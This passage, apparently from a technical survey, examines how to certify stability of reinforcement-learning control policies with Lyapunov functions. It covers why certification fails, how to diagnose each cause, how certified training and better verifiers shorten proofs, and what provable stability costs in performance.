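To get a stability proof, they replaced the teacher, a policy found by reinforcement learning, with a planner that used repeated linear approximations and switched to LQR near the target. The new tree copied this planner and used linear functions of the state instead of constant actions. The proof took 3.9 seconds and used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. It covers only the part of the tree that contains the target, where the policy is a single linear function. The certified region includes every state within 0.03 of the target in each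 coordinate.

Trees with constant actions have the same difficulty near the target as the cells of Kresse and colleagues. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that its tree keeps the pole swinging within a bounded range, while the neural network holds it at zero.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) repair trees when verification fails. They trace each violation back to the states that led to it and start half of the new training runs from those states. They also trained three VIPER trees for the cartpole and checked them. All three passed the ten-step test, but none could be certified for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the failure.

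For a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the repair ended in 53 of 60 runs with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The same loop without the traced states succeeded in 46. Both took at most five rounds of 100,000 training steps each. On the cartpole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93. No run was proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423.

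An engineer can also keep the network and use the simpler policy as a fallback. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) applies the network's action only if every possible next state stays in a set that a piecewise linear policy is proved never to leave. Otherwise, the piecewise linear policy acts. The method periodically improves this policy by training it to imitate the combined controller, and each update requires a new safety proof. The verifier never has to analyze the network. However, the engineer must first build a safe piecewise linear policy, and this method too proves safety but not stability.

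### Does the certificate pull the policy back towards a linear one?

No study seems to have shown whether a trained nonlinear policy keeps its original behavior after being changed so that it can be certified with a Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments couldn't show this because they started from LQR, which is linear. They also don't report how far their final controllers moved from LQR.

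V could pull a policy towards LQR, since a fixed V taken from LQR would favour controllers that resemble LQR. In the two-variable example from the first section, a joint search restricted to V = x₁² + x₂² had to change the do-nothing controller, but a search that could adjust V might leave it unchanged. Fitting V before changing the controller should therefore help to preserve a trained policy.

Limits on the controller can have a similar effect. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* caps the controller's slope at or slightly above the steepest slope of LQR. This allows nonlinear controllers but rules out much steeper ones, such as a policy that switches abruptly between full thrust in opposite directions. The loss used by Badings and colleagues also contains a penalty that grows with the policy's steepness.

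Chang, Dai and their colleagues found that training for a certificate can produce controllers that clearly outperform LQR. A controller therefore doesn't have to remain LQR to be certified, but their results don't show what happens to a policy that starts as something other than LQR.

In a simple experiment, one could take a policy that swings up a pendulum with a weak motor, train it jointly with V until the verifier accepts it, and compare its actions with those of the original policy and LQR throughout the certified region. The usual joint loss doesn't penalize deviation from the original policy's actions, so the comparison should also include a policy trained with such a penalty. The cruise control results suggest that this penalty may not be enough, because in an ordinary network every weight affects the action at many states.

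## Why reinforcement learning policies are hard to certify

When a search for a certificate fails, an engineer has to guess whether to retrain the policy or improve the search. Retraining can discard good behaviour unnecessarily if the search was at fault, but no search can find a valid certificate for an unstable loop.

Certification sometimes fails because of the procedure's settings, and an engineer who tries only one choice of settings could mistake this for a fault in the policy. When Badings and colleagues started from policies trained with other reinforcement learning algorithms, the outcome on the pendulum depended on two settings in the certification loss. With one choice, five of the twelve combinations of algorithm and training length timed out too often to count as successes, but with another, all twelve succeeded. On two other problems, the second choice failed for some policies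 that had succeeded with the first. The program also adjusts the policy, so these successes don't show that the original policies were certifiable.

A failed certification can have four causes:

- The policy doesn't stabilize the target.
- A certificate exists, but not in the class the engineer searched.
- The certificate is valid, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.
- The region of interest contains states that never converge.

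Nobody knows how common each of these is. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* notes that there are no standard benchmarks for properties that span many steps.

### The policy does not settle at the target

A policy's reward can depend very little on whether the closed loop converges to the intended state. For example, suppose the earlier system x′ = 2x + u has stage cost x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.99. The controller u = −1.5x halves the state at every step. If a small training error changes the policy to u = −1.5x + 0.01, the state settles at 0.02 instead of zero. Starting from x = 1, this raises the total cost from 4.32 to 4.42, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy training. But zero is no longer an equilibrium, so no Lyapunov function can prove convergence to it. If the engineer accepts 0.02 as the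 target, V = (x − 0.02)² certifies the policy.

The reward also ignores whatever would happen after a training episode ends. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, used the algorithm PPO to train a simulated robot to press a peg against surfaces of different stiffness. The peg could get close to its goal in under 2 seconds. They trained the policies in 8-second episodes but tested them for 16 seconds. Some trajectories oscillated and others drifted away. The share of trajectories with a final error above 0.2 rose from 0.06 percent after 5,000 training episodes to 0.85 percent after 9,000, although the returns looked stable throughout.

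The drift occurs because a policy can hold the peg near the goal for the length of an episode even when the loop's resting point is elsewhere. The oscillation occurs when the gain is too high for the stiffness of the surface. If the controller responds to the force error with gain k on a surface of stiffness s, then with the time constants in this experiment, each step multiplies a small vertical deviation by 1 − 0.2(1 + ks), so the loop is stable only if ks is below 9. The stiffness ranged from 1 to 31, so k must stay below 9 on the softest surface and below about 0.29 on the stiffest. A policy that maximizes average reward may use a gain that works well on most surfaces and oscillates on a few. When Song and colleagues added a stability constraint to the training, the share of trajectories with errors above 0.4 stayed at zero.

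In reinforcement learning, "stabilized" often means something weaker than convergence. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) trained policies on a real cartpole and counted the pole as stabilized once it stayed within 10 degrees of upright. Near the middle of the track, the training objective depends only on the pole's angle, so the cart can wander there without penalty. The policy has only three commands: move left at a fixed speed, move right at that speed, or stop. If the cart stops, a pole slightly off upright falls further, so the policy has to keep moving the cart and can keep the pole up indefinitely without the system ever coming to rest.

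Some policies converge to a cycle instead of a point. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) finds that policies with an internal memory settle into a cycle after adapting to a task and return to it after a disturbance. This stability is useful, but a certificate for a single point can't prove it. The engineer would need a function that is zero along the whole cycle.

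Long and colleagues require the condition only outside a ball around the target, to allow for policies that stop short of it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cartpole. The cartpole's ball includes a motionless cart at the centre of the track with its pole leaning about 29 degrees. Even if a verifier proved the condition everywhere outside the ball, we would know only that the state keeps returning to the ball, not that the policy balances the pole there.

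An engineer can test for this problem without a certificate, first by checking whether the policy's action at the target keeps the system there. If it does, and the closed loop has derivatives at the target, the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives usually show whether the target is stable. It is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 and unstable if any has an absolute value above 1. Simulations from nearby states, run for at least twice the length of a training episode, can then reveal slow drift or a small cycle.

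Joint training solves many of these problems. Yang and colleagues' controller formula makes the target an equilibrium for any weights, and a completed proof rules out drift and oscillation in the certified region. But joint training can't make a cart with three speed commands come to rest under an upright pole, and it is unsuitable for repeated motions such as walking.

### The certificate has the wrong form

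A pendulum with a weak motor is the standard hard case. With the parameters that Long and colleagues give, and treating the mass as if it were all at the tip, the angle θ from upright obeys

θ̈ = 10 sin θ + u,

where the torque u can't exceed 2 in either direction. The motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 11.5 degrees of upright. From the hanging position, full torque lifts it just 23 degrees. If the policy reverses the torque at the end of each swing, the next three swings reach 48, 76 and 116 degrees, and the fifth carries the pendulum over the top.

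Now suppose the pendulum starts at rest 45 degrees from upright. Gravity exerts a torque of 7.1, so the pendulum falls. By the time it nears the bottom, it is moving too fast for the motor to stop it, so every policy has to let it swing through.

This rules out every quadratic certificate. Let ω be the angular velocity and try

V = aθ² + bθω + cω²,

with θ between −π and π. At the start V is a(π/4)², or about 0.62a. As the pendulum passes the bottom, θ jumps from π to −π or the other way round. The jump reverses the sign of bθω and leaves the other two terms as they were. So on one side of the bottom bθω is not negative, and V is at least aπ², or 9.87a. V therefore rises to at least 16 times its starting value, even if the policy swings the pendulum up perfectly.

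No policy can avoid the fall, so joint training can't solve this by changing the policy. It needs a richer V, which an engineer can also use to certify a fixed policy. Long and colleagues do this with a learned value function and a multi-step certificate. Joint training has an advantage only when the system allows a different route to the target. In the two-variable example from the first section, the controller u = −2x₂ avoids the detour that made the simple V fail.

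Chen and colleagues tested two certificates on the same policy for a pendulum that could hit an elastic wall. A quadratic certificate met the decrease condition only on a region scaled down to 81 percent, while a certificate that also used the next state met it at full scale. The failure at full scale therefore came from the quadratic form, not from the policy.

A class of certificates can also be too narrow because it leaves out part of the state. On the real cartpole, a command takes about 100 milliseconds to have an effect, so Lange and colleagues give the policy the last six states and actions as inputs. The same cart position, pole angle and velocities can lead to different next states, depending on the recent commands. A V that depends only on the current readings can't account for those commands. Nor can it account for the internal memory of a policy that has one.

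The simplest test is to simulate the closed loop from the state where V did not decrease. If the trajectory reaches the target and stays there, the engineer should change V before changing the policy.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* suggests a more systematic test. Suppose the loop never leaves some small set around the target once it has entered it. Give a reward of 1 for every step spent in that set and 0 for every other step. From a state that is τ steps away, the total discounted reward is

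γ^τ/(1 − γ).

The total reward grows at each step until the state reaches the set, so 1/(1 − γ) minus the total falls at each step and can serve as a certificate. If the trajectory never reaches the set, the total stays at zero. The paper proves a more general result for random systems, provided that the expected time to reach the set is bounded. So if this particular function fails to fall at some state outside the set, either the policy never reaches the set from there or the estimate of the total reward is wrong.

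Estimation errors are a serious limitation. With γ = 0.99, the function decreases by 0.37 in one step from a state 100 steps away, but by only 0.00004 from a state 1,000 steps away. A small error in a learned value function would hide the smaller decrease. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they use a small grid world, where a program can solve for the values directly.

### The verifier's bounds are too loose

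A verifier can fail to prove a certificate that is perfectly valid. The program that Badings and colleagues use checks a condition at the centre of each cell and then adds a margin for how much things could change elsewhere in the cell. The margin is the cell's size multiplied by

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are upper limits on the slopes of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. A policy that switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions has a very steep slope, so the margin is large unless the cells are tiny.

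The computed limit can also be much higher than the true slope. One of the paper's examples is a small network with inputs p and q and output

max(0, 4p − q) + 2 max(0, q − p).

The output changes by at most 4 times the sum of the absolute changes in p and q. Multiplying the slope limits of the two layers gives a bound of 10, while the paper's tighter calculation gives exactly 4. If this network were the policy, the tighter bound would reduce L_π + 1 from 11 to 5, so the cells could be 2.2 times as wide. With four state variables, the verifier would need about 1/23 as many cells.

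On the pendulum, with the looser slope limits, the program failed to prove a 90 percent probability of reaching the goal safely. With tighter limits and the same kind of certificate, it succeeded in 191 seconds on average. Some of the gain may come from better training, because the slope limits also appear in the training loss.

Two policies that behave alike can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained two policies for a simulated unicycle that followed almost identical paths. A fast verifier produced much wider bounds for one policy because that policy's training had put little weight on keeping the bounds narrow. In another experiment, all the sampled trajectories of a linear policy avoided two obstacles, but the verifier's bounds overlapped one obstacle, so the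 verifier could not prove that the vehicle was safe.

In these experiments the verifier computes a box around all possible next states, then uses that box as the starting point for the following step. Each box includes some states the vehicle can't reach, and this error accumulates over the steps. An ordinary Lyapunov check avoids most of it by looking only one step ahead. A multi-step certificate is more affected, which is one reason Long and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning policies only on samples.

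Splitting the boxes makes the bounds tighter, but according to the survey, the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case. The survey also describes how, for policies with memory, a verifier usually can't determine which memory contents are possible, so it may report a violation that requires impossible memory contents.

One can recognize loose bounds by calculating the change in V exactly at a state inside the disputed box. Badings and colleagues call a state a hard violation if it breaks the certificate's actual condition, without the margin. A hard violation proves that this V is wrong, so smaller cells won't help. If their program finds no hard violations among the states it checks, it splits the cells, more finely where the shortfall is larger.

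The engineer can also use the size of the shortfall to estimate how much work remains. Suppose V falls by 0.3 at the centre of a cell and the margin is 1.2. For the proof to succeed, the cell has to be less than a quarter as wide, which in four dimensions means replacing it with more than 256 smaller ones. The verifier still has to check these smaller cells, because a decrease at the centre doesn't rule out a violation elsewhere in the original cell.

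Joint training can produce networks with gentler slopes and tighter bounds, especially if the training loss includes the bounds. It doesn't remove the exponential worst case, and a better verifier can sometimes achieve the same result without changing the policy.

### The region contains states that never converge

The PPO policy that Long and colleagues left out of their cartpole tests fails from some starting states, so no certificate can cover those states. The SAC and TD-MPC policies passed the check at every sampled state, which suggests that a controller can recover from nearly everywhere. The problem therefore seems to be the PPO policy rather than the choice of region. An engineer could retrain the policy, or certify it on a smaller region if the machine will never start from the states where it fails.

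In other cases, no controller can stabilize the system from every state in the region of interest. For example, if |u| ≤ 4, the earlier system ẋ = x³ + u cannot return to the origin from x = 2, so a region of interest that includes x = 2 is too large.

Any region that includes every angle of a pendulum has a similar problem, even with a strong motor. Policies often receive the angle as its cosine and sine, so a full turn brings them back to the same input, and the policy network is continuous all the way round the circle. The states in which the pendulum is at rest, one for each angle, form a loop around this circle. In each short time step, every angle changes by far less than half a turn and neighbouring states stay close together, so the loop still goes all the way round. If the upright position is stable, at least one state must never converge to it, because otherwise the whole loop would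 eventually lie close to upright and could no longer go round the circle.

Random testing will usually miss such states because they tend to form a very thin set, so it doesn't contradict the argument that Long and colleagues found no failures in the pendulum states they sampled. No one can prove that a continuous policy of this kind converges from the entire circle, so the engineer has to leave at least a thin band of states out of the proof.

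Comparing starting states can distinguish a region that is too large from a policy that doesn't stabilize the target at all. If the closed loop converges from every state close to the target but not from some states further away, the target is stable and the region is too large for this policy. A planner can then search for a sequence of actions that recovers from one of the failing states. If it finds one, a better policy could include that state in its region, but if it doesn't, recovery may still be possible because the planner can miss solutions.

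Joint training can enlarge the set of states that converge, which certifying a fixed policy can't do, but it can't make a state converge if the motor is too weak to recover from it. Yang and colleagues' condition allows for such states by requiring the Lyapunov function V to fall only inside the certified region, and it works just as well when the policy is fixed.

### Diagnosing a failed certification

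The tests are most useful in an order that begins with the state or box where the verifier got stuck:

1. **Calculate the change in V exactly.** Do this at the state the verifier reports, or at several states in the box it couldn't resolve. If V falls fast enough at all of them, split the box and try again. If the bounds approach the calculated values as the boxes shrink, the verifier needs more time or a tighter method.
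2. **If V doesn't fall, simulate the loop from that state.** Run it for at least twice the length of a training episode. If it reaches the target and stays there, keep the policy and try a richer V, a multi-step condition or a V that includes the policy's memory.
3. **If the loop doesn't converge, examine the target.** Check the policy's action there, the eigenvalues and some nearby starting states. If the loop fails here too, decide whether the remaining error matters. If it doesn't, certify convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, and prove separately that the loop stays near it. If it does, retrain the policy.
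4. **If the target is stable, look at the region.** Run a planner from the failing state. Retrain the policy if the planner recovers and the machine might start there. Otherwise make the region smaller.

Neither of the first two steps requires a new policy, so an engineer who starts joint training right after a failed search for a certificate may be replacing a policy that works.

Two earlier examples show how the procedure runs. For the do-nothing controller with V = x₁² + x₂², it ends at step 2. V really rises at (0, 1), but the simulation converges, so the engineer should change V. For the loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ on the box from −1.2 to 1.2, it ends at step 4. The simulation from x = 1 stays there, but the derivative at the target is 0.5, so the target is stable. The loop has no action left to change, so the engineer should choose a region that stops short of 1.

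The engineer should repeat the procedure after each repair, because one cause of failure can hide another. A swing-up policy might first need a ball around the target, then a richer V, then a region that excludes the thin band of states that never converge, and finally much smaller boxes wherever the policy reverses its torque.

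## How much training for verification eases the proof

Of the four causes of failed certification, loose bounds are the one that training could remove without changing how the controller behaves. Joint training is therefore often said to make the proof quick, because the controller is trained for verification. Published verification times have fallen steeply, for one drone from over an hour to under a minute. But this drop overstates the benefit of training for verification, because verifiers also improved over those years and some of the work moved from the proof into the training.

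### Why a proof can be slow when nobody can find a counterexample

Counterexample-guided training lowers the violation at individual states. Once the Lyapunov conditions hold at a state, the loss there is zero, and making V fall faster would not reduce it further. The verifier has to bound the violation over whole boxes, and its bound is usually somewhat above the true maximum. A box passes only if the conditions hold by a margin larger than this excess.

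In a ReLU network, the excess in the bound computed over a box is often roughly proportional to the box's width. Doubling the margin would then allow boxes twice as wide, so a system with six state variables would need only 1/64 as many.

The excess can be large for reasons that sampling states cannot reveal. In the earlier system x′ = 2x + u, the controller u = −1.5x halves the state at each step, and so halves V = |x|. Suppose the controller is given two more neurons, both computing max(0, x − 0.7), with output weights a and −a. Their contributions cancel exactly, so the controller's output is unchanged at every state. But on the box from 0.5 to 0.9, a verifier that encloses each neuron between its own straight lines can only prove that the two contributions sum to within 0.1a of zero. V actually falls by at least 0.25 on this box, so the proof still succeeds with a = 1, when the added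 error is at most 0.1. With a = 10 the verifier must allow for an error of 1, so it has to split the box.

The loss at any single state is the same for every a, so counterexamples alone will never make a smaller.

### Penalizing weights, then penalizing loose bounds

The mildest remedy is to penalize large weights. Yang and colleagues add the absolute values of all the weights to the training loss, which indirectly limits how steep the networks can be. In the example, this penalty would drive a to zero, because the two neurons contribute nothing to offset it. However, the penalty also applies to weights that the controller needs, and it does not depend on which boxes are hard to verify. Even with the penalty, the proof for the planar quadrotor took 1.1 hours, although the controller has only two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

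A stronger remedy is to run the verifier during training and use its result to update the controller. *Joint Differentiable Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) does this with polynomial certificates. At each update, an optimizer searches for a certificate for the current controller. If none exists in the chosen class, the optimizer computes c, the smallest relaxation of the conditions that would allow one. Because c is differentiable with respect to the controller's parameters, the next update raises the reward and lowers c together. When c reaches zero, the controller has a certificate.

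The method was tested on four systems with up to six state variables, and it found all five of the certificates sought, some for stability and some for safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which ran the same search after every update but did not use the results in training, found one. For the pendulum, the search found no certificate of degree six or lower for the controller trained this way, but it found a quadratic one for the controller trained with feedback.

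This is some of the most direct evidence that feedback from a verifier helps, but it doesn't isolate the difficulty of the proof. On one system, the controller trained without feedback was unsafe, so feedback improved the behaviour as well. The controllers were linear or simple nonlinear formulas, not neural networks. The Lyapunov conditions that Wang and colleagues state allow V to stay constant, so meeting them doesn't by itself prove convergence.

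Chaudhury and colleagues use feedback to train neural policies whose reachability bounds are less loose. At each training step, a fast program computes a box around all the states the vehicle could reach at each of the next 20 or so time steps. The loss penalizes boxes that are far from the goal, overlap obstacles or have a large volume. The two almost identical unicycle policies in the previous section came from runs that weighted the volume penalty differently, at 4 and 0.05. An earlier method estimated the gradients numerically, by comparing results for slightly different network weights. Differentiating the bounds directly cut the training time for one oscillator from 188 to 45 seconds.

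These are still only penalties, so training can end with a policy that violates the specification. The boxes also cover a fixed number of steps and don't prove convergence. In one run, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. This proves that the vehicle never leaves the step 22 box once it has entered, but not that it settles at a point.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a similar approach to certificates that a system avoids unsafe states, training on whole sets of states. It contrasts this with FOSSIL, a counterexample-guided tool that often needs many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data.

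### Training on boxes instead of states

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, bring this idea to Lyapunov stability. Certified training means lowering the verified bound itself, not just the violation at sampled states. They start from the joint loss of Yang and colleagues, which measures a violation g(x) at one state. For each box, the program computes a bound ḡ that g provably never exceeds there, and a gradient search finds the worst state x̂ it can. The loss averages

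max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ max(0, g(x̂) + ε)

over all the boxes, where ε is a small margin and λ a small weight. The second term removes obvious counterexamples quickly, which leaves the first to make the result provable. A further term prevents the certified region from collapsing. The program draws random states, and if too few of them lie in the region, it lowers V at the ones outside. Unlike the enlarging term of Yang and colleagues, this needs no reference solution from LQR.

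Gradient descent can lower ḡ because the bound is an explicit function of the weights. Li and colleagues explain in their 2026 tutorial that the verifier computes the bound with ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, using about as much computation as one backward pass in normal training. In the example with two cancelling neurons, the bound contains the term 0.1a, so lowering the bound shrinks a, even though a has no effect on the loss at any state.

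A single bound over the whole region of interest would be far too loose to train on. A fine uniform grid would waste most of its boxes on easy states. Shi and colleagues therefore let the set of boxes grow during training:

1. Divide the region of interest into a coarse grid of boxes.
2. Compute the bound on each box and adjust the weights of the controller and V to lower the loss.
3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box that has not passed in half. To choose the direction of the cut, try each state variable and keep the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
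4. Repeat the second and third steps until nearly all the boxes pass.
5. Hand the boxes to the full verifier, which checks them for the final weights and keeps splitting the ones that fail.

A final verification is necessary after training because a bound computed during training applies only to the weights at that moment, and a box of states that passed earlier can fail after a later update. A verifier normally starts from the whole region and has to find where to split it. Loading the boxes from training provides most of those splits at once.

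### What this saved on the planar quadrotor

For the planar quadrotor with full knowledge of its state, Shi and colleagues report that verifying their controller took 144 seconds, or 49 seconds when they loaded the boxes from training. Verifying the controller of Yang and colleagues had taken 1.1 hours. The certified volume was also larger, at 54.39 compared with 3.29.

Training took 1.5 hours instead of 8.1 minutes, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. Training takes about 82 minutes longer and each proof about 65 minutes less, so the method saves time overall only if the engineer needs at least two proofs, for example to check the same controller with a heavier payload. On the pendulum and path tracking, training was faster as well, and the total fell by about three quarters or more. The total also fell for a quadrotor controlled from sensor readings alone.

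Even this training left a lot for the verifier to do. The number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, and 4.4 percent of them, about 1.3 million, were still unproved when training ended. The verifier had to examine another 154 million boxes, about 120 for each unproved one. The unproved share varied widely between systems:

| System | Boxes at the end of training | Share still unproved | Boxes the verifier then examined |
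|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 69,000 | 0.0007% | 12 |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 596,000 | 1.6% | 60,000 |
| Cartpole | 3.8 million | 0.05% | 18,000 |
| Planar aircraft | 19 million | 4.4% | 41 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 29 million | 4.4% | 154 million |

The last two systems have six state variables each and very small controllers, so the number of boxes is likely to be a serious obstacle on larger systems. Shi and colleagues say their main limitation is the restriction to low-dimensional systems. They suggest splitting on the network's internal activations as well as on the state.

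The gain in volume is less certain than the gain in speed. Shi and colleagues allowed the drone to tilt twice as far in their region of interest, which doubles the volume of the box. Their certified region fills about 1 percent of its box, compared with 0.12 percent for Yang and colleagues. The baseline volume also varies between papers. Long and colleagues reported 103.3 for a planar quadrotor with the same older training method, perhaps on a different box, so the sixteenfold increase depends heavily on which run serves as the baseline.

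### How much of the gain comes from the verifier

A better verifier can speed up a proof without any retraining. Yang and colleagues verified networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, using alpha-beta-CROWN instead of an integer-programming solver. The time fell from 448 to 129 seconds for the cartpole and from 1,935 to 217 seconds for the planar aircraft, but hardly changed for the two smallest systems. Yang and colleagues also used their newer, weaker condition, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the verifier and how much from the condition. An engineer can use both without changing the policy.

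Shi and colleagues compare their networks with the earlier ones under alpha-beta-CROWN. Combining the two sets of results gives a rough breakdown, in seconds:

| System | Wu network, integer programming | Wu network, alpha-beta-CROWN | Yang network, alpha-beta-CROWN | Shi network, alpha-beta-CROWN | Shi network, boxes loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 7.8 | 11.3 | 33 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
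| Path tracking, wide steering range | 13.3 | 11.7 | 39 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Cartpole | 448 | 129 | – | 68 | 2.7 |
| Planar aircraft | 1,935 | 217 | – | 109 | 16 |
| Planar quadrotor | – | – | about 4,000 | 144 | 49 |

On the cartpole, changing the verifier made the proof 3.5 times faster. Certified training sped it up by a further factor of 1.9. Loading the boxes sped it up by a further factor of 25, largely because the program had already done the work during 49 minutes of training. The factor of 1.9 understates the effect of training, because the certified volume also rose from 0.037 to 1.35, and a larger region usually takes longer to verify. On the pendulum, the Shi network took about as long to verify as the Wu network, but its certified area was more than nine times as large.

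The planar quadrotor gives the strongest evidence for training, with a factor of about 27 before loading any boxes. Part of this may come from the verifier or the hardware. The times that Shi and colleagues list for the older networks match those published in 2024, so they probably didn't rerun those networks. On the pendulum, starting the program took most of the 11.3 seconds in 2024, but the whole proof later took 1.8 seconds, so something other than the networks must have changed. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a factor of only 5 for certified training on a planar quadrotor. It doesn't describe the setup, but the smaller factor would make sense if both networks had gone through the same recent version of the verifier.

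Verifiers have continued to improve. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses each bound computed over a box of states to shrink that box. Suppose the verifier wants to prove that F is positive for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and has found that F is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Then F can fail to be positive only where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5. Those states all fit in a square with sides of 0.5, so the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the original square. With six variables and a similar bound, it could discard 63/64 of the box. On some benchmarks, the method reduced the number of subproblems by 96 percent. It is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN and works on any network, however the engineer trained it.

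*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* changes both the network and the verifier. It limits the steepness of its networks and also bounds their higher derivatives. A bound based only on steepness has an error proportional to the width of the box. If the verifier also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on how fast the slope can change, the error is proportional to the square of the width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. Each box takes longer to check, but the verifier needs far fewer of them.

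Which networks are easy to verify also depends on the verifier. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that quadratic terms in V make the solver's linear objective quadratic, which generally slows an integer-programming proof. Yang and colleagues used a quadratic V for the quadrotor without this difficulty, because their verifier works with bounds. Certified training lowers the bounds of one verifier, and the benefit may not carry over fully to another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) could help test this, because it includes a set of Lyapunov problems that let competing verifiers work on identical networks, trained by the method of Shi and colleagues. The benchmark's organizers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network so that the problems would suit more verifiers.

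These timings compare one form of joint training with another. None compares a policy from reinforcement learning with the same policy after certified training, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how much verification time a change to an existing policy would save. Certified training could also adjust V alone, with the policy fixed, by differentiating the bound with respect to V's weights only. That would reduce the part of the excess that comes from V, but not the part that comes from the policy.

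### The planar aircraft

The times of 1,935 and 217 seconds for the planar aircraft, PVTOL, are for incomplete proofs. The code of Wu and colleagues skipped nearly half of the box on this system, and Yang and colleagues kept the same gaps so that the two times would be comparable. Training failed after Wu and colleagues corrected the code, so joint training had appeared to solve this system only because the verifier was checking too few states.

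Shi and colleagues have since trained a controller for this aircraft in about an hour and proved it stable with no such gap. The proof took 109 seconds, or 16 seconds with the boxes from training loaded. It covers a region with a volume of 47, just under 1 percent of the box.

This success shows that a neural controller for the aircraft can be certified. It may not be due to training on boxes, because Shi and colleagues also used Yang and colleagues' weaker condition, which Wu and colleagues did not. Yang and colleagues' training, which takes less compute, might therefore have worked too, but neither they nor Shi and colleagues report trying it on the aircraft.

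## What certified stability costs in performance

A controller trained so that its stability is easy to prove may use more energy or settle more slowly than one trained for performance alone. Part of this loss comes from requiring stability, since the best-performing controller may not be stable. An engineer who needs convergence has to accept that part whether or not anyone proves it. The rest comes from requiring a proof, and arises when the best stable controller has no certificate in the chosen class, or has one that the verifier can't confirm.

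For a given family of controllers and a cost to minimize, let J be the lowest cost in the family, Jₛ the lowest among its stable members, and J꜀ the lowest among those with a completed stability proof. Each requirement narrows the choice, so J ≤ Jₛ ≤ J꜀. Requiring stability raises the lowest cost by Jₛ − J, and requiring a proof raises it by a further J꜀ − Jₛ. The converse Lyapunov theorems show that stable loops generally have some certificate, so a richer class of Lyapunov functions V or a better verifier can bring J꜀ down towards Jₛ, but neither can lower Jₛ itself.

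These inequalities hold for the best controllers, which training seldom finds. A constraint can therefore improve a trained controller by steering training away from a bad result.

### Two small systems with opposite prices

Consider a system with next state x′ = 2x + u, stage cost x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.2. The optimal policy has a cost of 2.24x², but the state diverges. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, the stable ones have k between 1 and 3, and all of them have a cost above 2.5x². Requiring stability therefore raises the cost by about 12 percent. The Lyapunov function V = x² certifies every stable controller of this form, so requiring a certificate doesn't raise the cost further. Requiring faster convergence raises the lowest cost to 2.57x² if V must fall by at least 10 percent per step, and to 3.42x² if it must fall by at least 75 percent.

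Requiring stability no longer reduces performance when the discount factor is above 1/3, because the optimal policy is then stable. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems. With a suitable reward and discount factor, the optimal policy converges exponentially.

In the two-variable example from the first section, the performance losses are reversed. Every controller u = −kx₂ is stable there, so requiring stability does not reduce performance. Starting from (0, 1), the controller with the simple proof, k = 2, performs worse than applying no control only when the weight r on control exceeds about 2.2.

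An engineer can also choose a k in between. The total cost is

1.33 + 2.96(2 − k)² + 1.33rk²,

which is lowest at k = 2/(1 + 0.45r). The simple certificate V = x₁² + x₂² works only for k between 1.25 and 2.75, and this restriction starts to matter once r exceeds 1.33.

| Weight on control, r | Best k | Its cost | Lowest cost with the simple V | Price of provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 5.01 | 5.01 | None |
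| 2 | 1.05 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 11.03 | 23.83 | 116% |

The cost more than doubles in the last row, but the whole increase comes from the certificate, not from stability itself. V = x₁² + 5x₂² certifies the best controller in all three rows, so with this V the engineer can have both a low-cost controller and a proof of stability.

### What published results measure

Performance can mean reward, energy use, settling time or even training time, and a controller may do well on one measure but poorly on another. Pauli and Barreau's controller, for example, settled quickly but used a lot of energy.

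Most papers on certified control report the size of the certified region, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli still compare their certificates this way in November 2026. A larger region is useful, but its size doesn't measure how much energy the controller uses or how well it does its task. An engineer who starts the machine only from certified states may also be giving up others from which it would converge. For the iron ball in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the Lyapunov function V decreases on a larger set than any sublevel set the proof can use.

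Few studies directly compare the cost or reward of a formally certified controller with that of an unconstrained one on the same task. The repaired decision trees of König and colleagues lost some reward, but their proofs covered safety, not stability. Two studies compare neural controllers that have a stability proof with networks trained only for performance.

### Leaving the cost out of the training loss

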